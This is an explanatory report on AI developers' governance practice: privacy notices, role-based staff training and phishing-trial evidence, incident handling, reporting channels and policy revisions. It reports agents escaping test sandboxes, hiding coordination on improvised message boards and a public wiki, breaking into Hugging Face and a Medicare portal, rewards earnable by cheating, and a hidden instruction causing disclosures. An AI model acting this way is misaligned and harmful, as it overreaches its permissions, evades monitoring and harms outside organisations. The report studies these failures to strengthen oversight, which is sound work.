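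EU law is stricter when a company wants to use people's data for a purpose it didn't originally disclose. The company must tell them first, and if it relied on consent for the old purpose, it will normally have to ask for consent again.

### Whether frequent updates inform people or exhaust them

Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. A person who used ten services that each issued five new 3,346-word policies a year would have about 167,000 words to read annually, which would take about 11 hours at 250 words a minute.

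Few people will do this, and the available evidence suggests many have given up. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of chatbots and similar systems in which only 7 per cent had opted out of training. The other 93 per cent may include people who are happy to help with training, but many participants misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would achieve. Researchers use the term "digital resignation" for a related attitude, in which people worry about their privacy but feel unable to do anything about it.

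More detail doesn't necessarily help readers. Tao and colleagues describe research on iPhone apps in which richer privacy labels made people more worried and less willing to install an app but didn't clear up their misunderstandings. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer AI tools that answer questions about their privacy documents. These could save readers time, but a wrong answer would mislead people who were trying to check what the documents say.

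A company could update its policy less often to spare customers the notices, but that would be worse if its products kept changing, because the policy would no longer be true. Frequent versions also help journalists, regulators and researchers, who can compare every version and warn people about the few changes that matter. For example, Wheeler's note for Open Terms Archive, which tracks such documents, appeared the day after Anthropic announced its 2025 change.

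Length alone is also a poor guide to how easy a policy is to use. OpenAI's European policy of February 2026 is longer than the one before, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories*. But it explains the main settings in the text, so users no longer have to move between documents to find them. It also covers people in users' uploaded contacts, who may never have used ChatGPT. Somebody looking for one answer may find it faster in this document than in a short policy with five links.

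The better remedy is to publish every change but interrupt people only for the important ones. The email company could use these rules:

| Change | What customers receive |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording with the same meaning | An entry in the public change log |
| A new supplier that does the same job | An entry in the change log and the list of suppliers |
| Longer retention, new data or a new kind of recipient | An email 30 days ahead with the old and new wording |
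| A new purpose for data the company already holds | A question with no answer selected in advance; the old data stays out until they agree |

The person who wants the change shouldn't be the one who classifies it, since a product manager may mistake a new purpose for a clearer wording of an old one. All customers would get the email about the bank connection, and those who wanted to connect a bank would also see a short explanation on the screen for doing so.

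Neither King and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested whether people understood a notice, because both studied only documents. The email company could test this cheaply by asking 200 customers, a week after an update, whether it trains on their messages and how long it keeps failed tasks. If half of them get the answers wrong, it should rewrite the notice, even if its lawyers are satisfied with the policy.

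## What staff are taught and whether training works

The email company promises in its privacy policy not to train models on customers' messages. Suppose a researcher finds a folder of real emails that would make excellent training data. The company's check of data sources will stop her only if somebody labelled the folder correctly, so she also needs to know that she can't use it. Many of the company's other rules also depend on staff recognising a situation and knowing what to do. Companies usually prepare staff for this with training, but they can easily provide it without anyone learning much. The company and its figures are again invented.

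### What the training duties cover

Action 5 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for training that makes staff "familiar with" their duties and the organisation's risk management practices. This is a low standard, because an engineer can be familiar with the rule that logs are confidential and still not know whether she may open one when a customer asks her to.

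NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for an organisation's "personnel and partners" to receive AI risk management training that enables them to do their jobs in line with its policies, procedures and agreements (Govern 2.2). If an outside firm answers some of a company's customers, that firm's staff should be trained too. Organisations should also define, assess and document how they make sure that the people who operate AI systems are proficient (Map 3.4).

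In its playbook for the framework, NIST suggests training technical staff, such as developers, differently from the people who oversee them, such as lawyers and auditors. It also suggests that staff formally acknowledge their responsibilities and that organisations tell them about substantial changes to a system. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must meet two staff requirements, summarised in *ISO 42001 Requirements* by the consultancy Advisera. Clause 7.2, on competence, requires everyone involved in the company's AI work to have the right knowledge, skills and experience, and the company to keep records that prove it. Clause 7.3, on awareness, requires the same people to understand the company's AI policy, how their work contributes, and what happens if they break the rules. According to Advisera's *How to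 organize ISO 42001 training and awareness*, a company must define the competences each role needs and then evaluate whether employees have them. Education and experience count as well as training, so a company can meet part of clause 7.2 by hiring people who already have the skills.

The GDPR mentions training in Article 39, which lists the data protection officer's tasks. The officer must advise the company and the employees who process personal data on their legal obligations, and must monitor compliance, including the training of staff involved in processing. The officer doesn't have to teach every course. At the email company, the training provision would cover engineers who handle logs and support staff who read complaints, but probably not a researcher who works only with invented emails.

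Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to take steps to ensure AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use the systems on their behalf. AI literacy is roughly the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly and understand their risks. Companies must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

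Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

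The European Union said it made the change because strict duties didn't suit every kind of company and added to the burden on smaller ones in particular. That concern is fair for a small business that uses a chatbot, but the softer wording also applies to the largest developers. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, which may give companies a clearer idea of what regulators expect.

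None of these five instruments sets a course length, a pass mark or an interval between courses. Only NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 clearly call for companies to check what people can do.

### Training for each role

A general course on "responsible AI" would teach the email company's 300 employees much the same thing, although they make very different decisions. This plan for the assistant's launch starts from the decision each group has to get right:

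| Role | Decision | Exercise | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Whether to stop and report a suspicious request | A caller who claims to work in security asks for a login code | A new kind of attack, or a new way to report one |
| Researchers | Whether a dataset may go into a training run | Sort ten datasets, two of which contain customers' mail under misleading names | A new data source or a change to the privacy policy |
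| Evaluators | Whether a test supports the claim somebody wants to make from it | Find the flaw in an old test report | A new permission for the assistant, or monthly results that contradict a test |
| Engineers with access to models or user data | Whether a task requires real mail or the model's weights | Repair a planted fault with masked logs | A change of job, a new data store or an unexplained entry in the access log |
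| Support staff | Whether a complaint suggests a disclosure | Sort mock complaints, including some from people without accounts | A new feature or a missed complaint |
| Executives | Whether to launch when the evidence falls short of the limit | Rehearse a launch meeting at which the chief risk officer objects | A new limit, a request for an exception or a change of executive |
| Directors | Whether management's report answers the right question | Question a misleading one-page summary | A new director, a new product or a serious incident |

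The evaluators receive the company's flawed report on the confirmation step and must decide whether to combine the step's 80 per cent success rate with the filter's. Someone who has only memorised the testing policy may well approve the report, since the sample and the arithmetic are in order. A good evaluator will ask whether the volunteers saw only drafts that had got past the filter.

Support staff could easily turn away people who need help but have no account. In one mock complaint, a woman who has never used the product asks how a stranger's AI assistant knew about her cancer treatment. If the support script begins by asking for an account number, she can't answer. The exercise tests whether staff abandon the script and alert the privacy team.

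Barrett and colleagues advise developers to check or update all their high-priority risk management steps when they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. In the executives' exercise, the company gives them a launch file with an outdated list of foreseeable misuses, which leaves out the assistant's new link to bank accounts. It also tells them that a rival will launch next week. The company can then see whether anyone asks about the list before the vote.

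The directors' summary repeats the true but misleading claim that 98 per cent of hostile emails failed. Even a director who doesn't understand how the filter works could ask how many emails would have succeeded without it.

Training by role takes more effort to prepare, but it needn't take more total staff time. A one-hour course for all 300 employees of a company uses 300 working hours. The company could instead use those hours to give the 20 people with the most sensitive jobs 15 hours each, or about two working days.

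Developers should retrain staff, and review the risk register, at regular intervals and also when events require it. For example, engineers, evaluators and support staff need new exercises before the assistant gains access to bank accounts on 16 January 2027.

### What developers disclose

The best-known public accounts of how developers train their staff are the developers' voluntary reports to the OECD on how they apply the Hiroshima code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, lists 24 organisations that submitted reports in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The shortest report is nine pages, Anthropic's is ten, and Microsoft's is the longest at 60. The reports cover every part of the code, so even a long one may contain little about training.

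The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports, which arrived between February and April 2025. Most of the organisations were building AI risk into their general risk management or setting up separate AI governance, and these efforts "generally encompass staff training". This is reasonable evidence that training is common among organisations that chose to report, but weak evidence about frontier developers in particular, because the group included consultancies and research institutes as well as large technology companies.

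The OECD's summary gives no completion rates or measured effects. Outsiders would learn much more if each developer reported the content of its training, who completed it and what changed afterwards. The email company might report that its 40 support staff practised spotting disclosures, that 38 finished the exercise, and that the number of real complaints they sent to the wrong team later fell from six a quarter to two. Only that fall would be evidence that staff learned something, and it could have another cause, such as a better complaint form.

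### The hospital trial

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Training against them is easier to study than most workplace training, because an employer can send the same fake email to trained and untrained staff and compare how many in each group click.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and, over eight months in 2023, sent each person one fake phishing email per round. People in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, they saw a page that explained the trick, a method called embedded training. The page was either static, with advice to read, or interactive, with questions to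 answer. It was also either general or specific to the email the person had just received.

Training helped only slightly. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as which email people received, the trained groups had 9.5 per cent lower odds of clicking than the control group. Their click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. An attacker may need only one click, and in a company of 300 people where 12 per cent would otherwise click, a reduction of that size would lower the number of clicks from 36 to about 31.

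The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

Two features of embedded training help explain its small effect. Only people who click receive it, so roughly nine in ten employees got no training from a typical email. Those who did click completed only 24 per cent of their training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since people completed first and repeat sessions at almost the same rate.

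People who completed an interactive session later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than people who received one but left early. The trial didn't randomise who finished, so more careful people may have been more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think some of the difference reflects real learning, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who left it early. That comparison gives some support for learning, but answering every question takes more effort than reaching the bottom of a page, so the people who finished each kind of training may have differed.

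The medical centre also required an annual security course with videos and quizzes. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who hadn't taken it for more than a year. The course probably made little difference to who clicked, since studies of similar training find that quiz scores fall back within one to five months. But the comparison wasn't randomised and didn't include a group that had never taken the course, so it's possible that the course had a benefit that lasted all year without fading.

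### Other studies of security training

Many earlier studies were more encouraging. Most took place in laboratories with volunteers. In one, the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. Some workplace studies also found that people clicked less over time, but they had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell whether staff had improved or the later emails were easier to spot.

Other controlled trials in workplaces are closer to the hospital result. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain and colleagues studied 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months and found that embedded training made people more likely to click. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of fake emails. In a later, smaller trial by Lain's team, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning people of consequences if they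 failed again. This suggests the main benefit may come from reminding people of the threat.

More intensive training hasn't clearly solved the problem. Gordon and colleagues followed employees who had to take a demanding course after failing at least five phishing tests in two years. In the next five tests, these employees still clicked more often than their colleagues. But their record was much worse to begin with, so the comparison can't show whether the course helped.

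In a sample of 7,089 Korean organisations, Kweon and colleagues found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on training. But an organisation that trains its staff thoroughly may also buy better security software, so the result is weaker evidence about training than the randomised trials are.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The phishing results probably apply to AI developers' phishing training too. Criminals who want a model's weights have good reason to write more convincing emails than those in the trial. Software engineers may click on phishing links less often than hospital staff, but the trial can't show whether training would help them more.

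The findings on engagement are also relevant to general compulsory courses. People left the hospital's training pages because they had other work to do, and a researcher with a deadline has the same reason to hurry. But evaluators may take an exercise on whether a test is sound more seriously than a nurse takes a lesson on email links, because judging tests is their main job.

Privacy training is much further from what these trials measured. A phishing test measures whether people notice a trick, but many privacy mistakes don't involve one. For example, an engineer may copy customers' mail to her laptop because she wants to fix their problem by morning. The phishing trials are therefore weak evidence for or against teaching her about purpose limitation.

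Safety drills have more in common with embedded training, because both are simulations. The researchers who proposed embedded training argued that people learn from making a real decision and getting immediate feedback. In laboratory role-plays, people remembered what they had learned for at least several days. In the hospital trial, people closed between 37 and 51 per cent of training pages immediately, depending on the format. An engineer handling a mock emergency with three colleagues can't leave so easily, so the trial is not strong evidence against supervised drills, but it doesn't show that they work either.

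No frontier developer appears to have published a controlled trial of its own privacy courses or emergency drills. Such a trial is straightforward to run, but detecting a small effect requires many participants. Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,095 people in each group would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

The email company could train 100 people in January and another 100 in March, and give both groups the same exercise in February. The March group would serve as the control, and everyone would still get the training. But even if training cut failures from 20 to 10 per cent, the trial would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, so the company shouldn't abandon a course because of one inconclusive trial. It could repeat the exercise or run it jointly with other developers.

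### Measuring what staff have learned

Completion rates are popular because personnel software produces them automatically and auditors can check them quickly. They show whether people finished a course, which matters if a law or contract requires it. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7 per cent of employees were up to date with the annual course, but being up to date made no visible difference to whether they clicked on phishing links.

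The less useful course can have the higher completion rate. In the hospital trial, people completed 32.6 per cent of sessions with the general static page, the highest rate of the four pages, and 15.6 per cent with the general interactive page, the lowest. A manager who relied on these rates would have chosen the static page, although people who completed static pages were no less likely to click later than those who left them unfinished.

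The email company has four better measures:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Ten questions on which data researchers may use | Tests memory, and scores can fall back within months |
| Drill | A mock alert at 3 a.m., timed until somebody switches off the send function | Results depend on how hard the drill is |
| Observed behaviour | The share of requests for real mail that engineers didn't need to make | Somebody has to judge each request, and staff may feel watched |
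| Error rate | Complaints about disclosures that support staff sent to the wrong team | Serious errors are rare and have many causes |

A knowledge test is cheap and can reveal that staff misunderstand a rule. But people know it's a test, and someone who can define personal data may still fail to recognise it in a complaint. Drills are closer to real decisions, but their results are comparable over time only if the difficulty stays the same. If a company used the hospital's holiday email in January and its password email in February, the click rate could fall from about 31 to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

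The measure should also count false alarms, meaning ordinary complaints that staff send to the privacy team. Suppose a support worker receives 50 mock complaints, five of which involve disclosures. If she sends all 50 to the privacy team, she catches every disclosure, but the team has to read 45 complaints unnecessarily. After a few weeks of this, the team may start to ignore her.

Error rates come closest to measuring what the company cares about, but the worst errors are too rare to show whether a course works. If training cut disclosures from an average of 1 a month to 0.8, the company would need more than a decade of data to distinguish the improvement from random variation. It can evaluate the course sooner by counting more frequent mistakes that sometimes lead to a disclosure, such as unnecessary requests for real mail.

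For most roles, the most useful measure is probably a new version of the role's exercise, given with little warning three months after the training. By then, staff will have forgotten whatever they learned only for the test. The company should compare their results with those of people who haven't yet had the training, and check the results against real errors once enough have accumulated.

### When a safer default does more than a course

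After the hospital trial, its researchers recommended technical protection instead, according to the trade publication HR Dive. They suggested two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website. Someone led to a fake site by a convincing email can still type the password themselves, but they no longer have to spot the fake unaided.

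Limits on access can reduce risk in the same way. Suppose 60 engineers can open the email company's logs at any time, but only about six are repairing faults on a given day. If the company grants access for one day at a time, and only to engineers assigned a fault, the number of people who could leak the logs falls by about 90 per cent. A course that reduced careless mistakes by a tenth would leave most of the risk in place.

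Training is particularly weak against dishonest employees, who already know the rules. Action 6 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for a programme to detect insider threats and gives limits on access to unreleased model weights as an example of a safeguard.

A safer default works best when the same decision comes up often and software can identify the right answer, such as whether an engineer has been assigned a fault. Training is most useful for decisions that software has more trouble with, such as recognising that a confused letter from a woman without an account describes a serious disclosure, or that an evaluator has tested a control on the wrong emails.

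Staff also need to understand the defaults. If masked logs hide a detail that engineers need, engineers may start keeping unmasked copies on their own computers. The company should explain why it masks the logs and give engineers a quick way to request the missing detail. Without one, even trained engineers will have to choose between obeying the rule and doing their job.

Reminders cost less than either a course or a new access system. When an engineer opens a log, the screen could show a reminder that the log contains letters from people who never agreed to the company's terms. The later trial by Lain's team makes this worth trying, though people will soon stop noticing a reminder that appears fifty times a day, as they did with the assistant's confirmation screens.

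Warnings of punishment are riskier. They may make people more careful, but they can also discourage them from admitting mistakes, and a company can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about. UC San Diego Health told employees that their phishing test results would not affect their employment, and the email company should give staff the same assurance about its exercises.

Emergencies require both automatic controls and practised staff. In OpenAI's September incident, the training run continued for hours after monitoring had raised the alert. Automatically stopping every suspicious run would have been faster, but false alarms would also have interrupted legitimate work. If a person has to decide, a drill can show how long the decision takes at night and what causes the delay. Suppose the email company's engineer takes 40 minutes to switch off the send function because she thinks she needs her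 manager's permission and can't reach him. She needs more training if the policy already lets her act alone; otherwise, the company should change the policy.

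## How staff reports and incidents lead to changes in policy

After its slow drill, the email company had to choose between more training and a clearer policy. The company and its figures are invented. Real incidents lead to the same choice if the people who notice a problem can tell someone able to act on it. At OpenAI in 2026, staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody stopped the agents.

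### From a warning to a new rule

In March 2027, a man who has never used the email assistant complains that he has received a stranger's bank statement. A support worker remembers a similar complaint from the week before.

| Step | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The support worker sends both complaints to the privacy team and the engineer on call | Day 1, 10:00 |
| Triage | The engineer finds that the same hidden instruction caused both disclosures and rates the incident as severe | Day 1, 11:00 |
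| Containment | She switches off the send function and suspends the automatic deletion of related records | Day 1, 11:10 |
| Notice | The company informs the data protection regulator and the two users | By day 4 |
| Investigation | A team from outside the email product finds that the rule for account numbers can't read scanned statements | Day 15 |
| Corrective action | Engineers extend the rule to images and retest all three controls together | Day 30 |
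| Revision | The board adds scanned documents to the standard test in the policy and records why | Day 45 |
| Retraining | Support staff practise on the two complaints | Day 50 |

Containment comes before the investigation because the engineer doesn't yet know the cause. Switching off the send function annoys customers for a few days, but leaving it on could disclose more statements. The company also has to notify the regulator early, since the GDPR generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. It can supply missing details later.

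The investigators have to ask the two users for the original emails because the logs don't contain them. To protect privacy, the company keeps text only from failed tasks, and its software recorded both disclosures as successes. This is a reason to change what the logs record about outgoing attachments, but it doesn't justify keeping everyone's mail for a year again.

Companies can easily skip revising the policy, because the problem seems solved once engineers have repaired the rule. But if the policy's standard test still contains only plain text, the next version of the rule could pass with the same weakness.

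### Scheduled and triggered reviews

A scheduled review happens on a fixed date whether or not anything has gone wrong, and is the better way to catch slow changes, such as users gradually paying less attention to confirmation screens. California's SB 53 requires large developers to conduct a yearly review and to describe any criteria that trigger an update between reviews.

Incidents are the most obvious trigger for policy changes, and new capabilities are another. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible cybersecurity capabilities prompted OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework.

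Small problems can also justify a review when they build up. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than its staff could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month from April and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

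Reviews after an incident tend to concentrate on preventing the same incident. In April 2027 the email company's board will focus on scanned bank statements and may forget about mistaken deletion, which has caused no recent problems. The annual review should therefore start from the whole risk register.

### OpenAI and the missed warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

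OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team first saw an agent using an improvised message board and some unauthorised internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

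The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in the company's own systems, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

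Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The late-May observation is the most useful for policy writers because the company already had the information. One team had seen the agents' behaviour and another was repairing the damage, but the people in charge of the repair didn't have both pieces of information.

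OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during the tests that led to the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

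The investigation also traced the incident partly to tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, a cause that no alert would have revealed. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI is therefore changing its training to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible.

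September's incident was an early test of the new rules. Staff began reviewing the alert within minutes, much faster than in July, but the training run reportedly continued for about two and a half hours. If OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe, its staff missed the 30-minute limit. If OpenAI classed it as less severe, the company should explain why, given that a model had reached the live internet.

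Outside investigators could check only part of this history. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates exclude the late-May observation and the first response to the outage, so the public account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes mainly from the company itself.

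Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, brought another episode to light. In September, Fortune (2026) reported their finding that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki to exchange messages. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down, but the evidence of what employees knew is circumstantial. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

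On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned model behaviour. It came with six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. The timing suggests that press coverage contributed to the change.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July,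 though it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anybody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the activity either. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the partner, they did. Each side could have checked the connection before testing began. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

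Anthropic then changed its rules for outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It asked them to verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, state which systems the model may touch, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the test as it runs. Internally, a new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations once these practices were in place.

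Anthropic also changed its diagnosis of the incidents. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it described a security failure and two alignment problems: the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better-sealed test environments address the security failure but not the alignment problems. An incident policy should therefore let investigators revise their account of the cause, and the remedy, after the first fixes are in place. Anthropic was also planning an independent review by METR, with access to all the transcripts.

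### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

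Nobody seems to have recognised the breach for 54 days. OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded the breach during that review by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company told the Australian government by emailing a public address for security tips. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

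| Incident | First access | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July; Hugging Face had already detected the attack |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was hard to reach |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. A company that searches billions of runs does need time to sort through the many harmless oddities it will find, and Australian ministers described the impact as relatively minor. Prime Minister Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the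 breach.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents, and that the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The incident has also strengthened the case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI published its new disclosure framework six days after its email, but it is unclear how much the Medicare case influenced the framework.

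Developers should also learn from the unread email. The email company keeps a list of named security contacts at its main suppliers and customers, and its policy counts a notice as delivered only once a person has replied.

### What SB 53 requires after an incident

The bill passed by the California Legislature gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report later, so they have little reason to wait until an investigation ends.

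These deadlines would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach, which injured nobody. If the 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. That report would still have gone to an office in California. A developer's own policy therefore needs a separate deadline for telling the organisations and people affected.

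The law also doesn't define "discovering". An engineer might see something odd on Monday, her manager might confirm it on Friday, and a lawyer might decide two weeks later that it qualifies. The safest policy is to count from when an employee first had good evidence of the incident, even if nobody had yet classified it. Otherwise a company could gain time by reading its alerts late.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual figures on these incidents with the companies' names removed. The figures may show how often serious incidents happen, but customers won't be able to use them to compare developers.

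### Channels for staff and protection from retaliation

OpenAI's late-May observation probably didn't call for a whistleblower. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone was hiding anything, and an ordinary duty to pass it on might have been enough. Whistleblowing channels are for cases in which the normal route fails, for example because the manager who receives a warning wants to launch.

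SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it takes. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report.

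Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against these employees for taking such concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause for the concern. If she sues over a dismissal, she must first show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The higher standard matters because a company can nearly always find some fault in an employee's work. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues.

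The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a support worker who spots a dangerous pattern, or an engineer who only maintains a server, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also doesn't protect reports to journalists, and it wouldn't cover most privacy problems, which fall far short of catastrophe.

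A company that takes staff reports by email can improve its channel at little cost. It can accept reports about any risk from employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and give each report a random case number that lets the sender read replies and answer questions without giving a name. It can also assign each report to an investigator from outside the sender's department. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) suggests that developers also consider training staff in internal reporting.

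Some anonymous reports are malicious, many leave out details that investigators need, and the people accused may find it hard to defend themselves. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small company, because if only three engineers knew about a fault, anyone who reads the report can narrow the sender down to those three. These problems justify checking reports carefully and punishing attempts to identify the sender, but they are weak reasons to do without the channel, since staff would then probably stay silent or leak.

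### Measuring a healthy risk culture

The EU code calls for a healthy risk culture, which depends on staff being independent and able to challenge decisions. Their ability to challenge decisions depends largely on how the developer treated the last person who objected. Their independence depends on ordinary things such as pay. An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to judge a weak test good enough, even if nobody pressures her.

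The number of reports is a poor measure of a company's culture. If reports double in a year, the company may have twice as many problems, or its staff may trust the reporting channel more.

A better measure is how often staff reported a warning sign that they had noticed before an incident. Suppose the email company had 12 incidents last year, and interviews show that somebody had noticed a warning sign before eight of them but reported it in only two of those cases. If staff report the sign in six out of eight cases the following year, they have probably become more willing to speak up, regardless of the total number of incidents. The numbers are small, so the company should look at several years before concluding that reporting has improved. It should also track whether the reports reached the right people, which was where OpenAI's response failed.

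Anonymous surveys can reveal a fear of reporting problems that incident records don't show. The company could ask whether staff would report a problem that would delay a launch, and compare the answers from product teams and risk teams. It should combine the results for groups of fewer than ten people so that managers can't guess who gave a critical answer.

Staff will stop reporting if nothing happens afterwards. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. The email company could have a second person recheck one in ten dismissed reports, and tell all staff how many were wrongly dismissed.

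Many technology companies also hold blameless reviews, which look for causes without punishing individuals. Anthropic described its own investigation this way. This encourages honesty, but critics can fairly object that nobody is then held accountable for serious negligence. A workable compromise is to protect people who make mistakes and report them promptly, but not people who conceal a problem or retaliate against a colleague. Executives who ignored a documented warning should still have to explain why to the board.

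### Revisions that weaken a policy

Companies usually add rules after incidents, but they sometimes remove rules too. The best-known case of 2026 is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February, which dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

According to Security Careers Help, a website that drew on reporting by TIME, Anthropic replaced that guarantee with promises to be more transparent about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company's reason, according to the site's headline, was that it couldn't make commitments unilaterally.

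That reason deserves to be taken seriously. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most capable models may come from less careful companies, and the pause may not reduce the danger much. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also withdraw it openly before breaking it.

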